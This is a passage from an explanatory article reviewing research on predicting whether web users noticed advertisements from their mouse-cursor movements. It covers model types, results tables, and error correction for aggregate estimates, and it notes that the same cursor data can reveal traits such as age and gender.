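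Predicting whether someone noticed an advertisement is also easier than following their eyes. The prediction is a single answer for the whole visit, so the cursor can be away from where the person is looking most of the time, provided that people who notice the advertisement move it differently at some point from people who don't. They might drift towards the advertisement a second late, or pause before carrying on down the page. A single cursor position wouldn't show this, so a model has to learn from many complete paths which movements tend to go with noticing, without knowing where the eye was at any moment.

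## How models predict whether an advertisement was noticed

Researchers train a model on visits for which they already know, from a questionnaire or an eye tracker, whether the user noticed the advertisement, then test it on other visits. Since 2016, the models have changed mainly in how they represent the cursor's trajectory and how much they use the page's layout.

An invented visit makes the differences easier to follow. Mira looks at a results page in a window 1,280 pixels wide and 1,000 high. The only advertisement is a block on the right, 300 pixels square, with its centre at (1,050, 380). The script stores six cursor positions:

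| Time (ms) | x | y | Distance from the ad's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 | 674 |
| 150 | 480 | 260 | 582 |
| 300 | 640 | 380 | 410 |
| 450 | 800 | 380 | 250 |
| 1,800 | 680 | 470 | 381 |
| 1,950 | 440 | 470 | 617 |

Mira moved the cursor towards the advertisement, stopped 100 pixels short of its edge for more than a second, then went back and clicked an ordinary result.

### Features designed by hand

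In *Knowledge Module engagement*, Arapakis describes a 2016 study with Luis Leiva in which 300 people did a series of searches. The researchers recorded more than 115,000 cursor positions on Yahoo results pages with a knowledge module, a panel of facts about the subject of the search. They then tried to predict whether participants had paid attention to the panel and whether they had found it useful.

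Arapakis and Leiva's models used 638 features derived from the cursor positions, rather than the positions themselves. Each feature is a single number describing one aspect of the movement. Researchers can get that many features from a few dozen measurements by summarising each measurement in several ways. For example, the five steps in Mira's trajectory have speeds of 667, 1,333, 1,067, 111 and 1,600 pixels per second. The minimum, maximum, sum, mean and variance of these speeds would be five features.

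*A Price-Per-Attention Auction Scheme Using Mouse Cursor Information* (Arapakis, Penta and colleagues, 2020) lists a version of the measurements adapted to advertisements. They include acceleration, the angle of each movement, the time between positions, the distance from the advertisement's corners and centre, and the time before the cursor first enters it. Some are more abstract, such as entropy, which is higher when movements are less regular. Mira's trajectory has three moves towards the advertisement and two away from it, a closest distance of 250 pixels, a longest gap of 1,350 milliseconds and no hovers.

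The features go into a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts visits using simple tests, such as whether the cursor came within 300 pixels of the advertisement. Training determines which features and tests are useful, but researchers must first devise the features, many of which depend on the advertisement's location. For the advertisement study, the script had to log the cursor's distance from five points on the advertisement at every event.

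### One search, one advertisement, one question

The next generation of models used data from the 2020 experiment. Arapakis and Leiva recruited 3,206 people aged 18 to 66 through the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight. They started with 375 popular shopping queries and kept 150 whose Google results pages had at least one direct display ad. They left one advertisement on each page, either an organic ad at the top left or a display ad at the top left or top right.

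Each person did one search with a randomly assigned query, and a script shut out anyone using an ad blocker. Afterwards the questionnaire asked "to what extent did you pay attention to the advertisement?" on its five-point scale. The researchers dropped recordings with fewer than five cursor positions, about one second of movement, which left 2,289 visits:

| Advertisement | Usable visits | Noticed | Did not notice | Undecided |
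|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic, top left | 763 | 447 | 222 | 94 |
| Display, top left | 793 | 523 | 192 | 78 |
| Display, top right | 733 | 462 | 178 | 93 |

Dropping the shortest recordings and the undecided answers probably made the task easier than it would be on a real website, where some visitors hardly move the mouse and some could not say whether they had paid attention.

The recordings are publicly available as the Attentive Cursor Dataset, which also contains the saved pages and the positions of the advertisements. Without recruiting participants, anyone can use it to train a model that predicts whether an advertisement was noticed, but only on self-reported labels, since the dataset has no eye tracking.

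### The path as a sequence

A recurrent neural network needs no hand-made features. It processes the cursor positions one at a time and keeps a running summary of them. If $x_t$ is the position at step $t$, the simplest version computes

$$h_t = f(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1} + b), \qquad p = \sigma(v \cdot h_T + c)$$

Here $h_t$ is the summary after $t$ positions, a list of a few dozen numbers, and $f$ is a fixed non-linear function. After the last position, $T$, the function $\sigma$ converts the summary into a probability $p$. Training adjusts $W$, $U$, $b$, $v$ and $c$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

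$$L = -y \ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person noticed the advertisement and 0 if not. Suppose the network gives Mira a probability of 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if she noticed the advertisement and 1.17 if she did not, so training penalises a wrong answer more heavily than a right but hesitant one.

The networks in the 2020 studies took exactly 50 positions, so the researchers cut longer trajectories and filled up shorter ones with empty steps. Mira's input would be six pairs of coordinates followed by 44 empty steps. Each horizontal position is divided by the window's width, which makes her first pair (0.31, 200). The input contains no times, so her fourth and fifth positions follow each other just as they would if she had never paused next to the advertisement.

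Arapakis and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the sequence forwards and backwards and has extra parts to control what the summary keeps. They compared it with a random forest built on the 2016 features, and with a small network that received only the length of the visit and the numbers of clicks and hovers on the advertisement. The AUC scores on the 2020 recordings were:

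| Advertisement | Visit length, clicks and hovers | Hand-made features | Raw positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic, top left | 0.473 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Display, top left | 0.519 | 0.641 | 0.624 |
| Display, top right | 0.501 | 0.590 | 0.630 |

The difference between the random forest and the recurrent network was not statistically significant for any of the three formats. The network's advantage was mostly that it took less work, since it performed about as well without the features or the location of the advertisement. For display ads at the top left, the network's precision, recall and F1 were the same as those of a rule that predicts "noticed" for everybody. It still ranked people better than chance, as measured by AUC, but its probabilities were evidently almost all above 0.5.

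The network given only visit length, clicks and hovers did no better than guessing. Many websites count hovers, but they can be a misleading sign of interest. Mira's cursor approached the advertisement and turned away without hovering over it. Someone else's cursor might cross the same advertisement on its way to the scroll bar.

The recurrent network's AUC also varied with age, from 0.47 for people aged 18 to 23 to between 0.58 and 0.62 for the older groups. The youngest group had only 289 people, so its low AUC may be due to chance. Its cursor trajectories were also shorter, averaging about 17 positions compared with 24 for people aged 48 and over. The AUC differed little between men and women.

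### The path as a picture

Arapakis and Leiva also turned each trajectory into a 1,280 by 900 pixel image and gave it to neural networks designed to classify photographs. This was practical because 90% of the cursor positions were in the part of the page visible without scrolling.

The researchers drew each trajectory in five ways. One was a heatmap, with a soft-edged spot of 25-pixel radius at each cursor position. Another joined the positions with straight lines and put a green cursor at the start and a red one at the end. The other three showed the order of the movements by colour, by line thickness or by both. The researchers made each picture with and without a box marking the advertisement. Mira's trajectory, drawn as a plain line, would run to the right, bend and come back.

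The four image networks had already learned to sort about a million photographs into 1,000 categories. The researchers replaced the last layer of each network, which gives the answer, and retrained the whole network on the trajectories. This is called transfer learning, and it works because both photographs and cursor trails contain lines and edges. It suits small datasets, and the researchers had only about 400 training visits for each type of advertisement.

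Image networks beat recurrent ones for all three formats:

| Advertisement | Best recurrent network (AUC) | Best image network (AUC) | Picture used by the best image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic, top left | 0.631 | 0.690 | Colour and thickness, or plain lines with the ad marked |
| Display, top left | 0.560 | 0.708 | Plain lines with the ad marked |
| Display, top right | 0.614 | 0.739 | Plain lines |

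AUC can be a poor guide to the accuracy of a model's yes-or-no predictions. On organic ads, SqueezeNet and ResNet50 both reached an AUC of 0.690, but SqueezeNet's F1 was 0.680 and ResNet50's was 0.449. ResNet50 ranked people just as well, but at a cut-off of 0.5 it classified only 46% of them correctly. A company that used it to label individual visitors would have done better by answering "noticed" every time.

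It's hard to tell which picture works best. ResNet50 scored 0.739 for right-hand ads when the picture showed plain lines, but only 0.602 when it also marked the ad. An extra box should not make the task so much harder. The test set had about 190 people, so chance probably accounts for much of the difference.

Arapakis and Leiva suggest that the recurrent networks did worse because of the limit of 50 positions. But the average trajectory had about 20 positions, so the limit can't have affected most visits. It seems likelier that the recurrent networks did worse because they had to learn everything from a few hundred trajectories, while the other networks had already been trained on a million photographs.

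### AdSight

The 2020 models dealt with one advertisement at a time, but ordinary results pages often have several. AdSight, which Villaizán-Vallelado and colleagues published in 2025, makes a separate prediction for each slot on the page. They trained it on AdSERP, the laboratory recordings of 47 shoppers made with an eye tracker.

AdSight is a Transformer, the kind of network that also underlies chatbots, with an encoder for the cursor trajectory and a decoder for the slots. The encoder receives each cursor position with the time the cursor spent there, the type of slot beneath it and its place in the sequence. Mira's fourth position would become roughly (0.63, 0.38), 1.35 seconds, no advertisement, and 0.6 of the way through, so the input now includes her pause. The encoder converts each position into a list of between 16 and 64 numbers that also reflects the positions before and after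 it.

Most of the page is not advertising, so "no advertisement" would describe the cursor's location for much of a typical visit. The researchers therefore divided the rest of the page into auxiliary slots. Three cover the main column between the top and bottom advertisements, and one or two cover the free space on the right. Mira's page would have five slots: the advertisement, three auxiliary slots in the main column and one below the advertisement. The first four cursor positions can now differ in slot as well as in coordinates if the cursor crosses from one slot to another.

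The decoder starts from the slots. For each one it receives the position of the centre and the type, such as display ad on the right. It then calculates how much each cursor position should count towards the prediction for that slot. In the standard Transformer formula, the weight of cursor position $t$ for slot $s$ is

$$a_{st} = \frac{\exp(q_s \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q_s \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}$$

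where $q_s$ is a list of $d$ numbers computed from the slot, $k_t$ is a list of the same length computed from the cursor position, and the sum runs over all positions. A close match between the two lists gives a high weight, and the weights for each slot add up to 1. For Mira's right-hand advertisement they might be 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.15 and 0.05. The position where she paused would then count for more than the other five together.

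A final small network, the same for every slot, turns the result into a single number. Because the model repeats these steps for each slot, it can handle a page with one advertisement or fourteen.

#### Two kinds of prediction

The researchers trained AdSight for two tasks. In the regression task, it estimates how many seconds a person looked at each slot, or how many fixations the slot received. In the classification task, it estimates whether the person noticed each of four categories of advertisement: display ads at the top, display ads on the right, organic ads at the top and organic ads at the bottom. The model combines the numbers for all slots in a category and converts the result into a probability. If the number for Mira's advertisement were 0.8, the probability would be

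$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.8}} \approx 0.69$$

and AdSight would classify the advertisement as noticed.

For classification, AdSight labels an ad as noticed only if its slot contains a group of neighbouring fixations that is above the median in both total time and number. This rule is much stricter than requiring a single look. Edmonds found that people looked at least once at 99.7% of the rows of product ads at the top of these pages, partly because the rows are large and always visible when the page opens. By AdSight's rule, people noticed display ads at the top in 42% of cases. For these ads, the model is separating longer looks from shorter ones.

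On these labels, AdSight did better than the 2020 networks, which Villaizán-Vallelado and colleagues retrained on the same recordings:

| Category | Share noticed | 2020 networks (AUC) | AdSight (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display, top | 42% | 0.63 to 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Display, right | 46% | 0.61 to 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Organic, top | 44% | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Organic, bottom | 29% | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.86 |
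| Weighted average | | 0.66 to 0.69 | 0.81 |

Most of the improvement came from the slot-aware decoder. With the same cursor encoder but a simpler final stage that used slot information only to discard surplus outputs, the average AUC was 0.72. The paper also partly reverses the 2020 finding about pictures. Sequences gave better results than pictures for three of the four categories, while pictures did better for organic ads at the bottom. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because AdSight's sequences include times and slot types, which the 2020 sequences lacked.

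Some of AdSight's score may come from the page rather than the cursor, because an advertisement's position helps predict how long people look at it. Villaizán-Vallelado and colleagues removed parts of the slot and cursor data to see how much each contributed, but they report no version that used the slot data alone. It is therefore hard to say how much the cursor data adds.

#### An error of 1.69 seconds

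For viewing time, AdSight's mean squared error was 2.86. The error for one slot is the difference between the predicted and the measured time, and the mean squared error is the average of the squares of these differences. Villaizán-Vallelado and colleagues took the square root,

$$\sqrt{2.86} \approx 1.69 \text{ seconds},$$

and describe it as the average error per slot. Strictly, it is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. Errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.84 seconds on three slots would also give a mean squared error of 2.86, although their plain average is only 1.28 seconds. The typical miss was therefore probably smaller than 1.69 seconds, with some much larger ones.

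An error of 1.69 seconds still matters for a single advertisement, because a typical fixation in these recordings lasted about a fifth of a second, so a person can look at an advertisement several times in that period. The model with the simpler final stage had an error of 2.23 seconds by the same calculation. When AdSight predicted the number of fixations instead, its error was about seven fixations per slot.

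The researchers also tested which parts of the input mattered for predicting viewing time. The mean squared error was 3.22 without auxiliary slots and 2.94 with three. It fell to 2.86 when training also rewarded correct predictions for the auxiliary slots. Removing the time spent at each cursor position raised the error only from 2.94 to 3.05. Removing all cursor data except the coordinates raised it to 3.25, which is an increase in root mean squared error from 1.71 to 1.80 seconds, so a site that logged only cursor positions would lose little accuracy.

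Only training requires an eye tracker. A trained model needs just the cursor trajectory and the page layout, and the site already has both. Running the model usually takes a few milliseconds, according to Arapakis and colleagues, so a company could in principle have a prediction before the visitor's next page loads.

### How many seconds of movement are enough

Latifzadeh and colleagues, who made the AdSERP recordings, tested simpler models on the first 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds of each visit. One was a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM but with fewer parts. Its input at every step was the cursor's position and the advertisement's position and size.

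The other two models used Mouse2Vec, a network that Guanhua Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. Mouse2Vec converts each five-second stretch of mouse movement into 128 numbers. Its designers trained it in advance on other mouse data so that researchers can use the same numbers for many tasks. Latifzadeh and colleagues combined these numbers with the position and size of the advertisement and used them as input to two standard classifiers. A support vector machine fits a boundary between the two groups of visits, and a nearest-neighbour classifier labels each visit according to the labels of the most similar ones.

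The results for pages with display ads, each given as F1 and then AUC, were:

| Movement used | GRU | Mouse2Vec and support vector machine | Mouse2Vec and nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.70, 0.78 | 0.67, 0.71 | 0.57, 0.57 |
| 10 seconds | 0.73, 0.82 | 0.63, 0.67 | 0.54, 0.55 |
| 15 seconds | 0.72, 0.77 | 0.59, 0.59 | 0.54, 0.54 |
| 20 seconds | 0.69, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.55 |

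For organic ads, all the scores were higher:

| Movement used | GRU | Mouse2Vec and support vector machine | Mouse2Vec and nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.89, 0.94 | 0.86, 0.84 |
| 10 seconds | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.92, 0.95 | 0.85, 0.82 |
| 15 seconds | 0.90, 0.96 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.77, 0.76 |
| 20 seconds | 0.89, 0.95 | 0.86, 0.91 | 0.71, 0.71 |

The paper's text says that models scored best on both kinds of advertisement with five seconds of movement, but its figures show that the 0.73 for display ads came from ten seconds. Data beyond ten seconds helped little, since no score rose by more than 0.01 when a model received 15 or 20 seconds instead. An earlier study by Lukas Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva had also found the first few movements more useful than the full trajectory. A visitor who leaves a page quickly may therefore already have provided all the movement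 data a model can use.

Latifzadeh and colleagues suggest that this is because the longer people stayed on a page, the less likely they were to look again at things they had already seen, so later movements had less to do with the advertisement. The threshold for noticing also depended on both the duration and the type of advertisement, so the labels at 5 seconds were not quite the same as those at 20.

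Mouse2Vec did worse than hoped here, especially for display ads. Latifzadeh and colleagues suspect its training data contained few results pages, and they expect further training on their own recordings to help. Longer inputs may also have hurt the two classifiers, if each extra five seconds added 128 numbers while the number of training visits stayed the same.

### Questionnaires against eye tracking

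The GRU's F1 of 0.93 is far higher than any score from the 2020 networks. The same GRU reached only 0.56 for organic ads and 0.69 for display ads on the self-reported labels of the Attentive Cursor Dataset. Latifzadeh and colleagues attribute the drop to noisier labels.

The drop for organic ads was much larger, so it may have another cause as well. The GRU received the ad's position in both datasets. In the 2020 experiment, the tested organic ad was always at the top left, so its position provided little information about whether people noticed it. On the AdSERP pages, organic ads could be at the top or the bottom. Many visitors never scroll to the bottom, so a model could do well with little use of the cursor data by predicting that people noticed the upper ads and missed the lower ones.

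Two other findings on the same recordings fit this explanation. Edmonds found that people looked at only 36% of individual organic ads, so a large share were easy cases. AdSight classified top and bottom organic ads separately and reached an AUC of 0.72 for the top ones, compared with the GRU's 0.97 for all organic ads together. AdSight's stricter labels may also explain some of that gap.

The 2020 networks scored lower when they were retrained with eye-tracked labels. The best AUC was 0.74 with questionnaire labels and 0.65 with eye-tracked labels for display ads on the right, and 0.71 and 0.65 for those at the top. This counts against label noise as the main explanation, since eye-tracked labels should have raised the scores if noisy answers had been lowering them. The comparison is rough, though, because the 2020 figures are the best of 44 attempts and the laboratory pages usually had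 several advertisements competing for attention.

Page layout seems to account for much of the 0.93, so the 0.73 for display ads is a better guide to how well cursor movements predict whether someone noticed an ad.

### Models from 2026

Newer work has moved towards predicting what people choose or prefer. *Through Their Eyes* tunes models that process images and text so that they focus on the parts of a page where a particular person looked. On AdSERP, this improved click-prediction accuracy by more than 28% for one of the two models tested. The method learns from gaze rather than cursor movements, so a website would need some form of eye tracking to use it on ordinary visitors.

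Cursor movements on chatbot pages can also carry information. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, asked paid online workers to question two chatbots side by side and say which answer they preferred. With the workers' consent, the page recorded the cursor about ten times a second and estimated their gaze through a webcam. The final dataset covers 59 workers and 1,336 tasks, 695 of them with two answers to compare.

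Models that used only the text of the question and answers picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A random forest that used cursor and gaze features, such as how long and how far someone had read, reached 64%. Removing the cursor data lowered its accuracy more than removing the gaze data. Chang and colleagues attribute part of this to scrolling, because people had to move the mouse into the text box to read a long answer. With short answers, the forest relied much more on gaze.

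The 64% is probably a little high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all of their data, including the comparisons they later used to test the model.

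## How far a prediction can be trusted for one person and for a crowd

An AUC of 0.74 is not enough to work out how often a model is wrong about an individual visitor, because the error rate also depends on the cut-off and on the share of visitors who noticed the advertisement.

An illustrative site has 100,000 visitors, 66% of whom noticed the advertisement, about the same share as for organic ads in the 2020 experiment. Its model correctly classifies 70% of the people who noticed the ad and 65% of those who did not. A model with an AUC of 0.74 could achieve these rates if its scores formed two bell curves of equal width, one for each group.

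| | Noticed | Did not notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as having noticed | 46,200 | 11,900 | 58,100 |
| Cleared | 19,800 | 22,100 | 41,900 |
| Total | 66,000 | 34,000 | 100,000 |

The model predicts that 58,100 people noticed the advertisement, and 79.5% of them did. It predicts that the other 41,900 missed it, but only 52.7% of them did. In total, the model is wrong about 31,700 people, compared with 34,000 for someone who assumed that everyone noticed.

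The same model's flags are much less reliable when fewer people notice the ad. By AdSight's rule, people noticed organic ads at the bottom of the page in 29% of cases. At that rate, the model would flag 45,150 of the 100,000 visitors as having noticed, but only 45% of those flagged would have. Its "did not notice" predictions would become more reliable, with 84% correct.

The published results for real models have equally narrow margins. Arapakis and Leiva report recall averaged over the two groups in proportion to their size, which works out as accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. For the models with the best AUC, it compares with always answering "noticed" as follows:

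| Advertisement | Model's accuracy | Always answering "noticed" | Extra people right in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic, top left | 68.8% | 66.8% | about 4 of 201 |
| Display, top left | 74.5% | 73.1% | about 3 of 215 |
| Display, top right | 73.2% | 72.2% | about 2 of 192 |

A site can make its predictions more reliable by judging fewer people. On the same bell-curve assumption, a cut-off high enough to flag only 20% of the people who noticed the advertisement would wrongly flag about 4% of those who missed it. About 91% of the flags would then be right, but they would cover only 15% of visitors. People who missed the advertisement are harder to identify reliably. Even with a cut-off low enough to pick out only 20% of them, more than a quarter of the people picked out would have noticed it.

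### Correcting the total

These errors matter less when a site only needs the share of its visitors who noticed. Counting the flags gives 58.1%, which is too low because the model misses more people who noticed (19,800) than it wrongly flags (11,900). A site that knows both error rates can calculate the true share.

Let $p$ be the true share who noticed, $q$ the share flagged, $r$ the share of people who noticed that the model flags, and $c$ the share of the others that it clears. The flags come from both groups, so

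$$q = rp + (1-c)(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{q+c-1}{r+c-1}$$

With the numbers above,

$$p = \frac{0.581+0.65-1}{0.70+0.65-1} = \frac{0.231}{0.35} = 0.66$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With it, a model that is wrong about nearly a third of individuals can still give an accurate estimate for the group. The correction doesn't improve the individual predictions, so the site still can't tell which of the 41,900 cleared visitors saw the advertisement.

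Some commercial uses need only the total. In the auction that Arapakis and colleagues designed, an advertiser pays in proportion to the probability that people notice the advertisement. Suppose a site charged one cent for each visitor who noticed. From the 100,000 visits, it would earn 581 dollars if it billed by raw flags and 660 dollars if it billed by the corrected share, and nobody would have to know which 66,000 visitors had noticed.

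The correction also nearly triples chance variation, because it divides by 0.35. The 95% margin of error on the corrected share is about 0.9 percentage points either way with 100,000 visitors and about 9 with 1,000.

A bigger problem is that the site has to know the error rates. If it assumes the model flags 70% of the people who noticed, but the model really flags 65%, the formula gives 57% instead of 66%, and more visitors will not correct the error. Measuring the rates takes a lot of labelled data. The 2020 test set for right-hand display ads had about 139 people who noticed and 53 who did not. Error rates measured on so few people would leave a margin of about 19 points on the corrected share, however many visitors the site had. Asking those 192 people whether they noticed would give a margin of about 7 points. The correction is worthwhile only if the site has far more labelled visits,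 or wants to apply the rates to pages and months without labels.

The corrected share also depends on the definition of noticing used for the labels. For display ads on the right, 72% of people who gave a definite answer in the 2020 questionnaire said they had noticed the ad, while AdSight's eye-tracking rule gives 46%. These were different people doing different tasks, but the definitions alone could produce a large gap. A site that corrects with questionnaire-based error rates estimates how many visitors would say they had noticed the ad.

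Comparing two page designs requires less knowledge, provided the error rates are the same for both. If 66% of people notice the advertisement in one design and 60% in the other, the shares flagged as noticing it are 58.1% and 56%. The difference shrinks from 6 points to 2.1, but the better design still has the higher share. Assuming equal error rates is risky when the new design moves the advertisement, because people may then move the cursor around it differently.

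### Watching the same person again

A site that recognises returning visitors can combine many weak verdicts about one person. This cannot settle whether they noticed a particular advertisement on a particular day, but it can help estimate a stable habit, such as whether they usually look at display ads. Suppose each visit gives a reading of the habit that is right 70% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that most of 11 readings are right is

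$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{11-k} \approx 0.92$$

In practice, errors are not independent, because a model tends to be wrong about the same person in the same way each time. Some people's cursors closely follow their eyes, while other people leave the mouse still as they read. *Attentional Foraging on Search Results Pages*, the project page for Edmonds's reanalysis of the AdSERP recordings, reports that this difference is quite stable, with a split-half reliability of 0.84 for how closely a person's cursor tracks their gaze. Split-half reliability measures how well the results from two halves of each person's data agree, and 1 would be perfect agreement.

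Suppose the model is right 90% of the time about half of the visitors, whose cursors follow their eyes, and 50% of the time about the other half, who leave the mouse still. A single reading is then right 70% of the time on average. The majority of 11 readings is almost always right about the first half but still right only 50% of the time about the second, so it is right about 75% of people. If the model were 70% accurate for every visitor, that figure would be 92%. When the model is wrong about someone more often than right, additional readings make the majority less accurate. If it is right about a person only 30% of the time, the majority of 11 readings will be wrong 92% of the time.

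### Tests that may flatter the models

All of this assumes error rates for people the model has never seen, which the AdSERP baselines may not provide. Latifzadeh and colleagues split their data at random, with 1,710 visits to pages with display ads for training and 733 for testing. They do not mention keeping each person's visits together. The 47 participants made about 52 such visits each, so a random split would put roughly 36 of a typical person's visits in the training set and 16 in the test set. The network could learn how that person moves the mouse and how much they look at ads, which would help it in the test but not with a new visitor to a site.

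Villaizán-Vallelado and colleagues do not describe splitting the AdSight data by person either. The 2020 experiment avoided having the same person in both the training and test data because each person took part only once. However, several people saw each page, so the same page could appear in both.

The effect of the overlap is unclear. When Villaizán-Vallelado and colleagues retrained the 2020 networks on the AdSERP recordings, the recurrent network's AUC for display ads rose, while the best AUC for an image network fell. The labels and pages had changed too, so neither result isolates the effect of the overlap.

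One analysis of these recordings did test its model on new people, but it predicted clicks rather than noticing. It trained the model on 46 people, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 47. andyed reports an AUC of 0.727 using only the result's position on the page, and 0.865 after adding the way the cursor approached each result. Cursor data can evidently help with people the model has not seen, but part of the gain probably comes from the fact that the cursor has to approach a result before anyone can click it.

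#### What the layout predicts by itself

The 0.727 result is a warning for the attention studies because it was obtained without cursor data. Latifzadeh and colleagues gave their network the advertisement's position and size at every step, and either could predict attention. Lagun and Agichtein cite work by Buscher and colleagues in which an element's size and its closeness to the top left corner played a major role in how long people looked at it. Scrolling also matters because people often miss ads further down the page. Edmonds found that at least one organic ad was visible before scrolling in only about 38% of visits.

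The obvious check is to train the same model without the cursor data. AdSight does not report doing this, and its baselines all use cursor data too.

Their other tests suggest that the predictions depend heavily on the layout. The mean squared error for viewing time rose from 2.94 to 3.19 when they removed the slot's type, almost as much as when they kept only the cursor's coordinates.

AdSight's ranking of slots by viewing time depended even less on the details of the cursor's movement. Its score on NDCG, a measure on which 100 means a perfect order, fell from 95.89 to 95.75 when the researchers kept only the coordinates, and to 95.04 when they removed the slot type. The cursor may still be useful, since the coordinates may carry most of its useful information.

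Comparing AdSight with a very simple baseline, one that predicts the average viewing time for each type of slot whatever the visitor does, would largely show how much the cursor data improves its predictions. If the baseline's error were near 3, the cursor data would be adding almost nothing, but if it were 5 or 6, the data would be adding a good deal.

#### Errors in the eye tracking

The eye-tracking labels contain errors too. People normally look at what they click, but in 14.8% of visits Edmonds found no fixation within 250 pixels of the final click during the 1.5 seconds before it. If poor calibration caused some of these cases, it could also put a fixation on the wrong side of an advertisement's edge, which matters most for small text ads.

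### From the experiments to ordinary browsing

The participants in these experiments differed from typical web users. The AdSERP volunteers were all under 45 and were recruited through one university. The 2020 participants covered a wider range of ages, but they were paid online workers, who Arapakis and Leiva note often hurry to earn as much as they can. Both groups used a mouse with a desktop or laptop computer and searched for things the researchers had chosen.

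Latifzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that assigned queries are a limitation, and that most of their participants preferred to shop on Amazon. A person looking for their own shoes may already know which shops they trust. Each participant also did about 60 searches, so their behaviour may be more practised and regular than that of someone who searches once.

Both experiments also asked people to click something, so they leave out searches that end without a click, where cursor data would be most useful. Edmonds points out that people in the AdSERP task could not rephrase the query, open a second page of results or give up. Someone who gives up may never move the cursor towards anything, and the trajectory would then lack the moments before a click, when the cursor is closest to where the person is looking.

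Attention is harder still to predict on pages other than search results. In Lagun and Agichtein's comparison, attention concentrates at the top left of a results page but shifts to the right and further down on a social network page. A model trained on searchers' behavior would therefore predict attention in the wrong places. Their own model, which also uses the content of each part of the page, predicted gaze better than models that used only interaction data. To use it, a site owner has to divide each kind of page into meaningful elements first.

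The published error rates come from these participants and tasks, so using them in the correction formula for another site could give a precise-looking figure that is off by several percentage points. The models may still work outside the laboratory, and people who really intend to buy something might even move the mouse more purposefully.

### What a convincing field test would need

A good test would follow ordinary visitors to a working site as they did whatever they came to do, on their own computers. It would include touchpad users, people who leave without clicking and people who hardly move the cursor. The 2020 study dropped this last group, but a commercial site would have to infer their attention or count it as unknown.

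The test would also need a record of where people looked. Webcam eye tracking is the most likely way to get this outside a laboratory, but it doesn't produce valid data for everyone. The dataset used to check the accuracy of WebGazer, which tracks gaze through an ordinary webcam, has valid data for 51 of its 64 original participants. Researchers could compare the webcam with a laboratory tracker for some of the volunteers, to see whether the webcam is accurate enough to distinguish looking at an advertisement from looking at the result next to it. Volunteers would have to agree to the camera, which might change how they browse, so the study should run long enough for them to get used to it.

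Researchers should fix the model, the cut-off and the definition of noticing before they see the test data, and put all of each person's data in either the training set or the test set. Some test pages should come from sites and months absent from the training data. Alongside the full model's results, researchers should report how well the advertisement's position, size and time on screen predict noticing without cursor data.

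Claims about individuals and crowds need separate results. For individuals, the study should report how many flags and how many clearances were wrong, broken down by device and by how much people moved the mouse. For crowds, it should apply the correction to new pages and compare the corrected share with the share measured by eye tracking. At the error rates in the example, measuring the two rates well enough to bring the margin down to 3 percentage points would take about 7,500 people with one eye-tracked visit each, about 160 times the number who took part in AdSERP. To test claims about habits, the researchers would also have to follow the same people for weeks and check whether the majority verdict improves for those who leave the mouse still.

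## What else cursor recordings reveal about a person

Researchers can also estimate traits such as age or gender from cursor recordings made to study attention. Leiva and colleagues did this in *My Mouse, My Rules* (2021), using sessions from the online advertising project. That project's questionnaire had asked for people's gender and age group, so the trajectories already had labels.

The researchers kept 1,467 search sessions, one per person, leaving out people who had withheld these details or hardly moved the mouse. An average session had 25 cursor positions, covering just under four seconds of movement. They used the positions and their times to train a small recurrent network, written in five lines of code with a standard software library, to classify people as aged 18 to 35 or 36 to 66, and as male or female. They trained it on 90% of the sessions and tested it on the rest, about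 147 people. For comparison, they gave a random forest 52 hand-made features such as speed and acceleration.

| | Network (AUC) | Network (F1) | Random forest (AUC) | Random forest (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.712 | 0.653 | 0.528 | 0.531 |
| Gender | 0.650 | 0.641 | 0.489 | 0.523 |

The network correctly predicted the age group of 67% of people and the gender of 65%. The age result is more convincing because it has a plausible explanation. Earlier laboratory work had found that older people take longer to reach a target and make more pointing errors. The network's accuracy on gender was not significantly better than that of the comparison models, one of which always predicted the more common gender. Because the test set included so few people, either AUC could also be off by 0.08 or 0.09.

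A site could not rely on such a model to determine one visitor's age, but the model might still help an advertiser choose which of two products to show. Leiva and colleagues considered the threat serious enough to design a defence that adds noise to the cursor's path.

### The same people in training and test data

Earlier studies reported higher scores for age and gender. Leiva and colleagues argue that some of these scores came from data leakage, where information about the test cases gets into the training data.

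Their main example is a 2014 study by Yamauchi and Bowman, who predicted gender and feelings from the cursor movements of people watching short film clips. Each person supplied several samples, which the researchers split at random between training and test data. As with the random split of the AdSERP visits, samples from the same person could end up in both sets. A model could then classify a woman's test samples correctly by matching them to her training samples, without having learned anything about how women in general move a mouse.

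Leiva and colleagues suspect the same problem in a 2017 study by Pentel. They say a 2016 study of an online shop, by Kratky and Chuda, kept the training and test participants separate, but they fault it because the researchers could not verify anyone's age or gender. The 2021 labels are not much more reliable, since they came from a questionnaire that paid online workers filled in.

The random forest in the 2021 study used the same method as the earlier papers, and its scores fell to about chance when each person appeared only once. This fits the leakage explanation but doesn't prove it, because the earlier studies also used different tasks and, in some cases, days of data per person.

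### Recognising a returning person

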